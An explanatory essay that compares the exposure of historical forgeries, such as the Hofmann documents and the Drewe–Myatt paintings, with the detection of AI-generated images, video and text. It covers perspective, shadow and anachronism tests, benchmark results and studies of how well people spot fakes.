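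Laboratory tests in 2014 favoured authenticity. The papyrus was more than a thousand years old, and the ink resembled ancient soot-based ink. But old papyrus with blank space is on sale, and anybody can make ink from soot, so a competent forgery was about as likely to pass the tests as a genuine papyrus. The missing letter was much stronger evidence, because it was far more likely in a fake. Also in 2014, Christian Askeland found that a second scrap from the same owner had the same line breaks as an edition printed in 1924. King conceded in June 2016 that the papyrus was probably a forgery, after the journalist Ariel Sabar identified the owner as a man in Florida who had once studied Egyptology in Berlin.

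Other forgers copied published mistakes. The Vinland Map shares several mistakes with an eighteenth-century engraving of a real map of 1436. A small Greek manuscript of the Gospel of Mark, which the University of Chicago had owned since the 1930s, copies the text of a Greek New Testament printed in 1860, including its errors. Stephen Carlson spotted this in 2006, soon after the university put images of every page online. Some mapmakers have planted false details in their maps to catch copyists in the same way.

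### Forged histories

Forgers have long known that buyers often trust an object because of the papers that come with it. The *Augustan History*, an ancient collection of imperial biographies, cites an ivory book that readers could supposedly find in bookcase 6 of a library in Rome. The book never existed, and Godfrey gives it as an example of a reference invented by a forger.

John Drewe went further by planting forged documents in real archives. In the mid-1980s he met John Myatt, an English painter advertising "genuine fakes" from £150, and began selling Myatt's pictures as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists. Myatt used ordinary household paint, which a laboratory could easily have identified, but few buyers asked for a test because the papers looked excellent. Drewe had posed as a researcher and benefactor to get into the archives of the Tate gallery and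 the Victoria and Albert Museum, where he inserted forged catalogues, letters and photographs, so careful buyers who checked a picture against the archive found his record of it.

The scheme ran for about nine years. Mary Lisa Palmer, who directed the Giacometti Association in Paris, had doubted some of the pictures for years and searched the archives for faults in their paperwork. The scheme was exposed in 1995, when Drewe's former partner gave his papers to the police and Myatt confessed. A court convicted both men in 1999. Archivists then had to work out which of their own records Drewe had tampered with. Signed provenance records for digital media are partly an attempt to make planting false records harder.

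Mark Hofmann, a document dealer in Salt Lake City, forged papers on the history of the Latter Day Saint movement from 1980 to 1985. The most notorious was a letter in which the church's founder, Joseph Smith, meets a spirit that changes from a white salamander. Kenneth Rendell, a prominent dealer in historical papers, found the ink, paper and postmark consistent with the period and wrote that "there is no indication that the document is a forgery". He later explained that he had found no evidence that it was genuine either. Jerald Tanner was more suspicious, although he published attacks on the church and had good reason to welcome the letter. In 1984 he noticed that it resembled passages in an 1834 book hostile to the church.

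Hofmann studied the tests, took paper from old books and made ink to a historical recipe from a book about forgers. For his most ambitious fake, a lost sheet from 1639 called the *Oath of a Freeman*, he made the ink with soot from old paper in case anyone carbon-dated it. He also invented a history for it by planting another sheet with the same title in a New York bookshop and buying it to get a receipt.

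Debts led to Hofmann's exposure. In October 1985, when he could not deliver documents he had promised, he killed two people with bombs and injured himself with a third. The bombings gave investigators a reason to compare his finds with genuine papers of the same period. A microscope showed that the ink on his documents had cracked like alligator skin, and the forensic examiner William Flynn reproduced the cracks by ageing ink with chemicals. Hofmann pleaded guilty in January 1987.

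### How long exposure took

The table measures each gap from the making of the forgery where the date is known, and otherwise from its first appearance.

| Forgery | Made | Exposed | Gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | about 757–767 | 1440 | about 680 years | Anachronisms (external); Constantinople named too early (internal) |
| Wise's pamphlets | 1887 to about 1906 | 1934 | 28–47 years | Paper (material); letter f (external) |
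| Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* | 1936–37 | 1945 | 8 years | Confession, then resins in the paint (material) |
| Vinland Map | after about 1920; surfaced 1957 | 1974; Yale agreed 2018 | 17 years; 61 years | Ink (material); copied mistakes (external) |
| Hitler Diaries | 1981–83 | 1983 | up to 2 years | Paper (material); copied mistakes (external) |
| Hofmann's documents | 1980–85 | 1986 | up to 6 years | Murder inquiry, then cracked ink (material) |
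| Gospel of Jesus's Wife | surfaced by 2011 | 2012; owner traced 2016 | 1 year; 5 years | Copied slip (external); owner (provenance) |
| Drewe and Myatt's paintings | about 1986–95 | 1995 | up to 9 years | Informant and confession; planted papers (provenance) |

The decisive event was a confession for Van Meegeren, a murder for Hofmann and a quarrel for Drewe. All three men's forgeries had material faults that a suitable test could have found earlier, but nobody had a strong enough reason to run one. Anyone predicting exposure from the number of errors in the fakes would therefore have expected it too soon.

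Access mattered as much as age in how quickly forgeries were exposed. The diaries were exposed eleven days after *Stern* announced them, and the Chicago manuscript was exposed in the year its images went online. Specialists began to doubt the Vinland Map and the Gospel of Jesus's Wife almost as soon as they could see photographs, but agreement took nearly four years after the Gospel was presented and more than fifty for the map. An editor deciding whether to print something can act on early doubts, and *Stern* would have saved a lot of money by doing so.

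### What forgers and critics taught each other

The historian Anthony Grafton argued in *Forgers and Critics* (1990) that scholars developed their methods for judging old texts largely in response to forgers, and that forgers improved in response to scholars. He wrote that forgery and philology, the close study of texts and language, "fell and rose together" (quoted in the London Review of Books), and he called the forger "the criminal sibling" of the critic (quoted by the Biblical Archaeology Society).

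Some forgers were skilled critics themselves. The *Letter of Aristeas*, probably from the second century BC, tells how scholars in Alexandria translated the Jewish scriptures into Greek. Its author knew the Alexandrian scholars' methods and has the translators compare variant manuscripts as they did. He also includes a supposedly word-for-word memorandum from the king's librarian, Demetrius, but Godfrey points out that Demetrius was never librarian under that king. In 1498 the Italian friar Annius of Viterbo published ancient histories he had invented, together with rules for telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. The Dutch scholar Erasmus proved that a correspondence between Seneca and Saint Paul was fictitious, and according to Grafton he also forged a work and attributed it to Saint Cyprian.

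Forgers and critics may not have improved steadily. Critics also learned from sources other than forgeries. *Toward a Conjectural History of Conjectural Histories* traces Valla's tools to rhetoric, the art of persuasive argument, which he shared with many other humanists. Dunne warns against imagining that forgery moved from primitive to sophisticated, and suggests that forgers of each age supply what people then want or need to believe. The cases in the table support him. Kujau's diaries came more than forty years after Van Meegeren's paintings and were far cruder, but *Stern* badly wanted them to be real. Grafton also found that excellent critics became much less careful with texts that suited their own beliefs.

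For a forecast, the most important part of his thesis is the difference between old fakes and new ones. A painting cannot change after its sale, while chemistry, digital imaging and the study of language continue to improve, so the *Emmaus* was easier to expose in 1968 than in 1937. But the next forger can read about the test. Van Meegeren knew about the alcohol test, and Hofmann thought about carbon dating. The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi generally knew which pigments to avoid, but he was caught over a picture supposedly painted in 1914 because a tube of white paint contained titanium that the label did not mention. Titanium had already exposed the Vinland Map. A published test therefore keeps catching careless forgers and those unlucky with their suppliers, but it catches a shrinking share of careful ones.

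### Forgeries that nobody has found

The table includes only forgeries that were exposed. Undetected ones still hang in museums under somebody else's name, so any average of the known cases makes critics look better at detecting forgeries than they are.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 forgeries enter circulation, half of them clumsy and half skilful. Each year critics expose 10% of the remaining clumsy ones and 0.5% of the remaining skilful ones. After 50 years they have exposed about 497 clumsy forgeries and 111 skilful ones. A historian who studies those 608 will find that half were exposed within about eight years and that more than four in five were clumsy. But critics took about 22 years to expose half of the original 1,000, and 389 skilful forgeries remain undetected.

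Nobody knows how many forgeries exist, but known cases give some indication. Myatt painted about 200 pictures for Drewe, and the police recovered fewer than half of them. Scholars have identified more than 200 fake medieval miniatures by an unknown painter called the Spanish Forger, who worked on real medieval parchment around 1900. Libraries bought many of them as genuine. Shaun Greenhalgh worked from his family's home in the north of England and sold fakes of many periods for seventeen years. His family aroused suspicion only when they offered three "Assyrian" carvings with the same ownership story as an earlier sale. Grafton estimated that perhaps half of the surviving legal documents from the Merovingian kingdoms of early medieval France are fakes.

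Critics have also condemned genuine objects. Grafton's book includes the Praeneste fibula, a gold brooch from Italy with one of the oldest Latin inscriptions, among the forgeries, but tests in 2011 supported its authenticity. The Van Meegeren scandal made experts wary of a small painting of a young woman at a keyboard instrument, and many did not accept it as a Vermeer until shortly before its sale in 2004. According to the Tertullian Project, nineteenth-century scholars also rejected ancient documents that later discoveries vindicated. Cases like these are not enough to calculate the false-alarm rate of historical criticism, but it was clearly above zero even when experts had years to think.

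### Where the comparison with AI fails

Five of the eight cases in the table involved a test of paper, paint or ink. A generated image has none of these. Its nearest equivalent is the statistical trace, which a forger can mask. Testing for that trace also requires that somebody kept a good copy of the image. A painting in a museum store stays more or less as the forger left it, but the copy of an image that reaches a checker may have been compressed several times.

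Historical forgeries were also harder to replace than AI images are. Van Meegeren spent about six years developing his technique. A visible flaw in the *Emmaus* would have lost him months of work and a scarce old canvas, so he had a reason to accept small faults. A failed AI image takes almost no effort to replace. The old forgers also produced far fewer works. Wise and Forman made about a hundred pamphlets in about twenty years, and Myatt made 200 pictures in about nine. Scholars could argue for decades about a single map, but no laboratory could give that much attention to every image one person can generate in an afternoon.

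It also matters whether investigators can find someone to question. The police could arrest Van Meegeren, and a journalist could visit a papyrus owner at home. Hofmann's and Drewe's entire frauds collapsed once investigators knew who had handled the objects. An anonymous account may not lead investigators to anyone, but its earlier posts and a picture's first upload can still provide partial provenance.

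Checkers today have an advantage over Valla, who had to reconstruct the Latin of a society that had vanished a thousand years earlier. Most AI fakes that fact-checkers meet show places that still exist and events from the past few days, so they can phone witnesses and check locations on a map. They can sometimes expose a fake in an hour, whereas historians took several centuries to expose the Donation of Constantine.

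Exposing an AI-made picture within an hour may still be too slow. A forged painting has to go undetected for years, because its owner wants to resell it and its maker wants to stay out of prison. A false picture of a riot or a candidate may need to go undetected only until people have shared it or the polls close. The Hitler Diaries lasted eleven days in public, which would be a very long time for such a picture. Tests for AI-made pictures also become unreliable faster. The alcohol test for old paint was still in use when Van Meegeren defeated it, whereas misshapen hands went from a standard giveaway to an unreliable one within a few years.

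## Measurements of the errors that generators make

Other signs of AI-made media stopped working before misshapen hands did. They disappeared for several reasons, and those reasons can help us guess which of the remaining signs will last.

### Signs that stopped working

In June 2018, Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu, at the University at Albany, reported that people in face-swap videos hardly ever blinked. The software had learned from photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes shut. A few weeks after the team posted a draft online, strangers sent them links to face-swap videos in which people blinked more normally.

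Skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat, and a program can recover a person's pulse from ordinary video. From 2019 Umur Ciftci, Ilke Demir and Lijun Yin used this signal to tell real faces from fakes, on the theory that a face swap would destroy it, and Intel later built a detector on the idea. In April 2025 a team from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin reported that high-quality face swaps do have a pulse, which matches that of the person whose video drives the fake. Better software carries over more of the original footage, so the pulse appears without anyone adding it deliberately. The team thought that the pattern of blood flow across a face might still expose fakes.

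Mismatched earrings, DARPA's example of a semantic error, were typical of generative adversarial networks. Developers have since largely replaced these networks with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Such a change can remove one sign of AI generation and create another. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*. The lighting on a face is roughly a mixture of nine basic patterns, and an analyst can estimate the weight of each by fitting a 3D model to the face. The weights for faces from diffusion models differed noticeably from those for real faces, while the weights for faces from adversarial networks were almost the same as for real ones. An earlier test of Farid's had worked better on faces from adversarial networks than on faces from diffusion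 models.

Errors in hands and lettering were typical of the diffusion era. In April 2023, *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* listed faulty fingers, distorted limbs, wavy edges and impossible camera angles among many errors. Furze (2026), in *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?*, dates easy giveaways to 2021–2024 and the first marked improvement to late 2024. In July 2026, an expert told CBS News that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared (*Can you spot an AI image?*, 2026). These dates are based on impressions rather than measured error rates.

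*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) directly compares how generators handle lettering. One of its prompts is for a stone monument engraved with a particular name, dates and quotation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image got everything right, while Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 produced only unreadable marks. FLUX.2 engraved the correct name and dates in the wrong place, and Ideogram 3.0 replaced the dates with an unrelated number. Better lettering can turn an internal error into an external one, since anyone can see that Hunyuan's monument is wrong but only somebody who knows the dates would notice Ideogram's mistake.

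| Sign | First reported | Reported as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Too little blinking in face swaps | June 2018 | Later in 2018 |
| Mismatched earrings | By 2019 | No clear date; typical of an older type of generator |
| No heartbeat in face swaps | 2019 | April 2025 |
| Extra or merged fingers | Early 2020s | Between late 2024 and 2026 |
| Garbled lettering | Early 2020s | By 2026 in the best generators, not in all |

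### Three tests of geometry

Perspective errors have attracted more careful measurement, because geometry gives an exact standard. In a simple model of a camera at the origin, looking along the Z axis, a point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the picture at

x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z

where f is the distance from the lens to the sensor. Take a straight line in the scene that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After a distance proportional to t, it appears at x = f(X₀ + ta)/(Z₀ + tc). As t grows, the starting point matters less and less, and the line approaches

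x = fa/c, y = fb/c

This position, the vanishing point, depends only on the line's direction, so parallel lines converge on the same point in the picture. If c = 0, however, the lines are parallel to the sensor and stay parallel in the picture.

An analyst who runs the vanishing-point test, for example on the roofline and window rows of one wall, relies on this rule.

The shadow test relies on the fact that a point on an object, its shadow and the light source all lie on one straight line, as Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*. Straight lines stay straight in a photograph, so lines drawn from shadows through the matching points on objects all meet at the light. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, so the lines meet at the rays' vanishing point, which often lies outside the frame. If the sun is behind the photographer, the lines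 cross below the horizon, and the analyst has to extend them past the shadows instead of past the objects.

Reflections work the same way. A line from any point to its mirror image meets a flat mirror at a right angle, so all such lines are parallel. When the camera views the mirror obliquely, the lines must share a vanishing point.

### Applying the shadow test

Suppose an analyst suspects that somebody has added a man to a street scene. Two posts and the man all have clear shadows. The analyst marks the tip of each shadow and the top of the object that casts it, measuring their positions in pixels from the lower left corner. The analyst then draws a line through each pair of points and extends it upwards.

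| Object | Tip of shadow | Top of object | Where the line is at height 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post | (0, 0) | (100, 200) | 400 pixels across |
| Second post | (500, 0) | (475, 200) | 400 pixels across |
| Man | (900, 100) | (820, 310) | 633 pixels across |

The lines from the posts cross at (400, 800), which must be the position of the light. The man's line misses it by 233 pixels. If the light had cast his shadow, the shadow's tip would be 100 pixels further to the right.

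The analyst then has to check whether careless marking could explain the gap. Extending the man's line makes it more than three times as long, which magnifies any marking error. Sideways errors of five pixels at both ends would move the line by about 28 pixels at height 800, which is far too little to close the gap, even with similar errors on the posts.

Not every picture allows such a clear result. Farid advises choosing points with a distinct shape, such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone, because a rounded shoulder has no obvious counterpart in its shadow. If the lines are nearly parallel, a tiny mistake can move the crossing point a long way. Some lenses bend straight lines, which the analyst must correct first. The scene can also mislead, since a street with two lamps has two crossing points and an old house may have a sagging roof. On a cloudy day there are no sharp shadows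 to use.

When Farid first developed these tests, the main concern was people adding objects in Photoshop. Ordinary computer graphics pass the tests because the software calculates each picture from a 3D model of the scene. AI generators usually have no explicit 3D model and learn from the statistics of real pictures, so one might expect their pictures to fail.

### Early measurements of geometry

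Early image generators made errors of perspective. In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), Farid examined pictures from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator. Buildings and shadows were generally consistent with their immediate surroundings but not across the whole picture. Reflections were often implausible, presumably because they were less common in the training pictures.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for such errors at a much larger scale. They collected 525,000 real pictures of rooms and streets, captioned them with AI models, and gave the captions to four generators. Then they trained three programs to separate real pictures from generated ones, without giving them the pictures themselves. One received only the straight lines in a picture, another an estimate of its perspective at each point, and the third the outlines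 of objects and their shadows.

To make sure that the programs were not relying on statistical traces, the team trained an ordinary detector on pixels, then tested the programs on pictures that this detector got wrong or could only guess at. On one set of indoor pictures, the pixel detector scored an AUROC of 0.51, which is almost chance, while the program given only lines scored 0.82. Across all the tests, the three programs scored between 0.72 and 0.97. They were trained on pictures from a single generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and two other generators. They did not work on pictures from DeepFloyd, although programs trained on DeepFloyd pictures did.

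The results also show that separate checks overlap. On indoor pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion XL, the line and perspective programs each missed about 13%, and the shadow program missed 35%. All three missed 2.2% of the pictures, about four times the roughly 0.6% expected if their misses were independent. The line and perspective programs tended to miss the same pictures, as expected, since both measure perspective. The shadow program was the weakest of the three but added more new information.

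A program can reach an AUROC of 0.8 without four in five generated pictures breaking the laws of perspective, because it can learn any difference between the real and generated collections. For example, many of the real street scenes came from cameras on cars, and a generated scene might have a different viewpoint without containing any mistake. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple counts of lines and shadows already separated the two collections better than chance. But when they mapped which parts of a picture had influenced the programs, the maps often highlighted real faults, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different lights.

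Sarkar and colleagues suspected that more training data would not solve the problem, because correct perspective requires distant parts of a picture to agree precisely. They speculated that developers would have to change the design of generators. They were more cautious in their subtitle, which ended with "for now".

### Whether generators still make these errors

Farid still used the tests in a 2025 TED talk, described in PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'*. His example was a generated picture of four captured soldiers. It had the wrong kind of digital noise for a camera, its parallel lines had no common vanishing point, and its shadows did not fit the light. Farid argued that AI "fundamentally doesn't model the physics and geometry of the world" and therefore tends to break their rules.

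People continue to find AI-made images with perspective errors. Van Ess's picture of a courier's office, with its mislabelled television, also fails the vanishing-point test. Foley (2026), in *Can you spot all the clues that prove this AI 'photo' isn't real?*, reports that the labels on a box do not follow the box's perspective. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings with inconsistent vanishing points from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. These examples cannot show how common such errors are, and the three generators in *ControlVP* are old by the standards of late 2026.

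The best evidence on newer generators comes from *GenOlympiad*. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 requests, covering nine skills, that they expected to be difficult for even the best image generators. One request was for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. An automatic judge awarded a point only if the picture met every hard requirement, and its answers matched human judges' answers on 95% of a sample of questions.

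OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 fully met 1.3% of requests about perspective and 3D shape, and GPT-Image-2.5, released in 2026, fully met 18.4%. Google's Nano Banana Pro reached 11.2%, compared with 5.5% for the original Nano Banana. These gains count against any claim that generators cannot learn geometry, but even the best model failed to fully meet more than four in five requests. However, the requests were chosen for their difficulty. A drawing in three-point perspective is harder to produce than a picture of an ordinary street, which is usually all a forger needs.

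Progress was slower on physics, such as where jets of water land when they leave a tank at different heights. GPT-Image-1 met 5.1% of the requests, and GPT-Image-2.5 met 8.1%. These figures seem to support Farid, but the physics score rose to 25% when GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrote each request before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. Presumably the language model worked out where the water should land and described it. With rewriting, the score for perspective and 3D shape fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, perhaps because it is harder to explain in words how a hundred lines should converge than where a jet of water lands.

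A forger can also repair the geometry afterwards. Okumura and colleagues built a tool that lets a user draw the correct outline of a building over a faulty one, then regenerates only the strip between the two outlines. They trained it on about 50,000 views of London with known vanishing points. The user still has to notice the error and draw the correct outline, but a forger who knows the vanishing-point test could do both.

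*Fill My Mirror* (2026) presents a method for filling in a mirror so that the reflection fits the room, along with a score for whether reflections in real pictures are correct. *MirrorWorld* (2026) fills in mirrors in video. In one of its experiments, flipping the visible scene and pasting it into the mirror supplied only 16% of the mirror's pixels on average, because most of the content needed lay outside the frame or inside the mirror. A generator therefore has to invent much of a reflection, and an analyst can compare the reflection with the scene only for objects that are visible both in the mirror and outside it.

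The most useful measurement would compare how often ordinary street scenes from a current generator and photographs fail the shadow and vanishing-point tests, using several thousand of each. Sarkar and colleagues came closest to this, with generators from 2023.

### Anachronisms in pictures of the past

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) is the most systematic study of errors of date. It covers 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music, and ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, including five separate decades of the 20th. Three generators each made ten pictures for every combination of activity and period, 30,000 in total. The prompts were short, along the lines of "a person listening to music in the 18th century", and did not ask for historical accuracy.

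To check the pictures, the team had a language model list objects that might wrongly appear, such as headphones in the 18th century, and turn each into a yes-or-no question. Three vision-language models then answered the questions for every picture, and the team used the majority answer. The check found laptops in the 1930s, smartphones in the 1950s and a vacuum cleaner in the 19th century.

Stable Diffusion 3 had the most anachronisms. The check flagged 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures. FLUX.1 Schnell came next, and Stable Diffusion XL had the fewest. Anachronistic clothing was the most common error, appearing in about 2–5% of the pictures with anachronisms. Audio devices and ironing equipment were less common overall, but they almost always appeared when the language model had predicted them for a particular request. A request that mentions listening to music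 seems to produce headphones whatever the century.

These rates are uncertain because the automatic check agreed with most human judges only 75% of the time when De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested it on 1,800 of the Stable Diffusion 3 pictures. Even a check that wrongly flagged a fifth of a set of faultless pictures would agree with accurate human judges 80% of the time. The study shows that anachronisms occurred and that some activities reliably produced them, but the true rate for any one period could be well above or below the reported figure.

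Many of the pictures do not look like photographs, which also limits what the rates mean for fakes. For the 17th century, 93% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL looked like engravings, and 88% of those from FLUX.1 looked like paintings. Most pictures of the 1910s and 1930s were in black and white and could pass for old photographs, so the 25% rate for the 1930s is more relevant for checking a supposed archive picture. All three generators date from 2023 and 2024, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić did not test any that can search the web.

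### Contradictions between several pictures

Staelens, Mareen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets*, tested whether software can find a contradiction between two pictures of the same object from widely separated viewpoints. They took 3D scans of 1,029 objects and made a copy of each with a small part bent out of shape. Then they rendered both versions from 24 directions and paired views no more than 120 degrees apart.

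Some pairs showed the original object in one picture and the bent one in the other, which is a real contradiction. Other pairs showed the same version twice. The hardest pairs showed the bent object in both pictures, because it looked odd but was consistent. An older method, MEt3R, wrongly flagged 61% of the pixels in the bent parts of these pairs, while the team's own program, DEFECt3R, flagged 1.5%. But DEFECt3R found only about a fifth of the truly contradictory pixels, compared with nearly two thirds for MEt3R.

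When judging whether a pair of pictures contained a contradiction, older methods did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52, while DEFECt3R reached 0.71. This is still weak in practice. Just under a third of the test pairs contained a contradiction, compared with 39% of the pairs that DEFECt3R flagged, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. A simpler version of the program, given the exact camera positions, reached about 2.3, but a checker with two pictures from social media would not normally know those positions.

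The contradictions came from bending 3D models, not from a generator, so the results don't measure how often generators make such errors. Generators are also changing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that Google describes Nano Banana Pro as accepting up to fourteen reference pictures and keeping five characters consistent. They warn that several pictures made from the same references can seem to confirm one another. Agreement between pictures that may share a source is therefore weak evidence that an event took place, even if a contradiction between them would still be strong evidence against it.

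### Physical errors in video

Generated video can also contain physical errors, such as water appearing from nowhere or a ball hitting another without passing on any of its motion. In March 2025 Hritik Bansal and colleagues published VideoPhy-2, a benchmark in which people watched generated clips of everyday actions and rated whether each one matched its description and obeyed common-sense physics. On the harder actions, the best generator met both criteria in only 22% of clips. Errors involving the conservation of mass and momentum were especially common.

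That figure is more than a year and a half old, and newer video generators will probably do better. It also counts clips that were physically sound but did not match the prompt, which a viewer who never saw the prompt would not notice. The benchmark's earlier 2024 edition used different descriptions, so comparing the two would not show how fast the errors are disappearing.

Researchers are also trying to find such errors automatically. Staelens and colleagues describe GeCo, a 2026 method that estimates movement and depth in neighbouring frames and marks the places where the two are inconsistent. It needs frames that overlap heavily, which a continuous clip provides. A table that slowly changes shape while the camera circles it could look right to a viewer in every frame and still fail this kind of test. But a fake clip may last only a few seconds, and a forger can choose a subject that hardly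 moves, such as a person talking at a desk.

### Invented facts and citations in text

References to works that do not exist are the easiest factual errors to count in generated text. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews and looked up every reference. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, a drop of about two thirds. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantial mistakes. This is one of the few studies that gave the same task to two generations of a model.

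In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported that it had confirmed 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is roughly one paper in a hundred, but it is not an error rate for any model. Nobody knows how many authors used AI, and authors and reviewers had presumably already removed some invented references. The count also leaves out any that GPTZero's software missed.

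A reference to a nonexistent paper is a strong sign of AI use, because people who type their own bibliographies misspell names and get years wrong but seldom invent an entire article. However, it shows only that somebody used AI for the reference list, and the rest of the paper may be their own work. A language model with access to a library catalogue can look up each reference before including it, so the error remains mostly in text from people who did not use such a tool or did not check the references.

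### Fastest and slowest improvements

Hu and colleagues provide the best comparison between kinds of error because they tested successive generators from the same companies on the same requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each generator fully met for the six skills that matter most for spotting fakes.

| Skill | OpenAI: GPT-Image-1 → 2.5 | Google: Nano Banana → Pro | ByteDance: Seedream 4.5 → 5.0 Pro |
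|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 11.4 → 30.4 | 7.8 → 41.5 | 3.0 → 19.0 |
| Agreement between distant parts | 2.6 → 9.8 | 1.3 → 24.4 | 1.8 → 13.7 |
| Perspective and 3D shape | 1.3 → 18.4 | 5.5 → 11.2 | 0.0 → 9.9 |
| Counting and measuring | 2.7 → 13.2 | 1.3 → 17.1 | 5.7 → 10.4 |
| Physics | 5.1 → 8.1 | 6.3 → 13.1 | 8.5 → 13.8 |
| Facts about the world | 3.9 → 6.8 | 4.1 → 10.5 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

Averaged over the three companies, lettering improved by 23 percentage points, physics by 5 and facts about the world by 4. The real improvement in lettering may be larger, because the judge left out pictures it could not analyse, for instance those with unrecognisable text, and this happened more often with weaker generators.

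The slow progress on facts fits the expectation that external errors will outlast internal ones, but progress on some facts may be easy to speed up. The test included national flags, time differences and current air quality, which a generator with a search tool can look up. Wu and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana 2 can search for images. It scored 13.9% on facts, more than any other image generator in the test, although it was well behind Nano Banana Pro overall. Rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol also raised GPT-Image-2.5's score on facts from 6.8% to 17.8%.

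Generators that people can download and run themselves improved much less. FLUX.1 dev and its successor, FLUX.2 dev, each met 3.5% of all requests. Hu and colleagues warn that their requests are too hard to reveal much about weaker generators, and they did not test the newest downloadable models. Even so, an error that the best commercial generators no longer make may still appear for some time in fakes made with free ones.

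Most other errors have not been measured repeatedly over time, so there is no trend to project. The dates for hands rest on opinion, and the anachronism study covers generators from only two years. Nobody has repeated Sarkar and colleagues' tests on the generators of 2026, and the work on contradictions between pictures has not yet included generated ones. Most of these studies also examined only AI output. They can show that fakes contain fewer errors than before, but a likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which the same checks flag genuine photographs, videos and bibliographies.

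## Controlled tests of people and of machine checkers

In a controlled test, researchers know which items are genuine, so they can measure how often a check flags those. Usually a person or an AI model sees one picture at a time and says whether it is real or AI-made.

### How well people tell fakes from photographs

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports the largest test of this kind. Negar Kamali, Matthew Groh and colleagues collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 visitors to a public website. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, visitors judged 149 photographs and 450 generated pictures of people in similar scenes. The team had made more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept ones that did not look fake at first glance.

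Visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs. They wrongly flagged the other 26% of photographs as fake, so they flagged generated pictures about 2.9 times as often as photographs. A visitor's flag should therefore raise the probability that a picture is fake from 20% to about 42%. These averages leave out every image that more than 90% of visitors judged correctly, which removed 68 generated pictures but only four photographs. The detection rate for all 450 generated pictures would therefore be a few points higher.

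The share of correct answers ranged from 32% to 99% across the fakes and from 28% to 92% across the photographs. A visible fault can prove that an image is fake, but nothing visible in a photograph proves that a camera took it.

To learn which faults people notice, the team examined the 218 pictures that visitors had judged correctly less than 80% of the time and sorted the faults into its own five types. It also had a language model sort 34,675 comments in which visitors explained why they suspected a picture.

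| Type of fault | Example | Share of the 218 pictures | Correct answers on pictures with this fault | Share of comments mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Slack guitar strings | 59% | 64.1% | 21% |
| Anatomical | A neck that is far too long | 51% | 65.0% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | 39% | 64.9% | 30% |
| Physical | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9% | Too few to score | 15% |
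| Sociocultural | Japanese businessmen hugging at work | 6% | Too few to score | 4% |

Average accuracy was almost the same for the three common types of fault, but many pictures contained more than one type, so the averages cannot show how much each fault helped. Functional faults were the easiest to overlook. Visitors' answers were between 40% and 60% correct, close to chance, for a third of the pictures with functional faults, compared with just over a fifth of those with anatomical or stylistic faults. Visitors mostly wrote about bodies, although objects that could not work were more common in the pictures examined. Pictures with several faults could also fool visitors. One with a misshapen hand, an oddly shaped table and strangely soft skin did so 62% of the time.

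Inconsistent shadows and historical mistakes are among the errors analysts now have most reason to care about, but they are among the rarest types, with only 20 and 12 examples respectively. The experiment provides almost no evidence of how well ordinary people spot them.

Kamali and Groh expected fakes to be easier to spot in crowded scenes than in portraits, but the results only partly supported this. Visitors recognised 72.7% of generated portraits, 77.2% of full-length pictures, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups. Leaving out the most obvious fakes may have narrowed the gap, because the team found it hard to generate scenes other than portraits without noticeable faults. Still, 16% of generated portraits ranked in the most deceptive tenth, compared with 3% of posed groups.

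The website gave some visitors more time per image than others, and those with more time did better. Visitors recognised 72% of the fakes after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on photographs rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds and then stopped improving. They were therefore about 2.6 times as likely to flag a fake as a photograph after one second, and about 3.6 times as likely after twenty. Extra time helped most with functional faults, where the gain from one second to unlimited time was 18 percentage points, compared with 11 for anatomical and stylistic faults.

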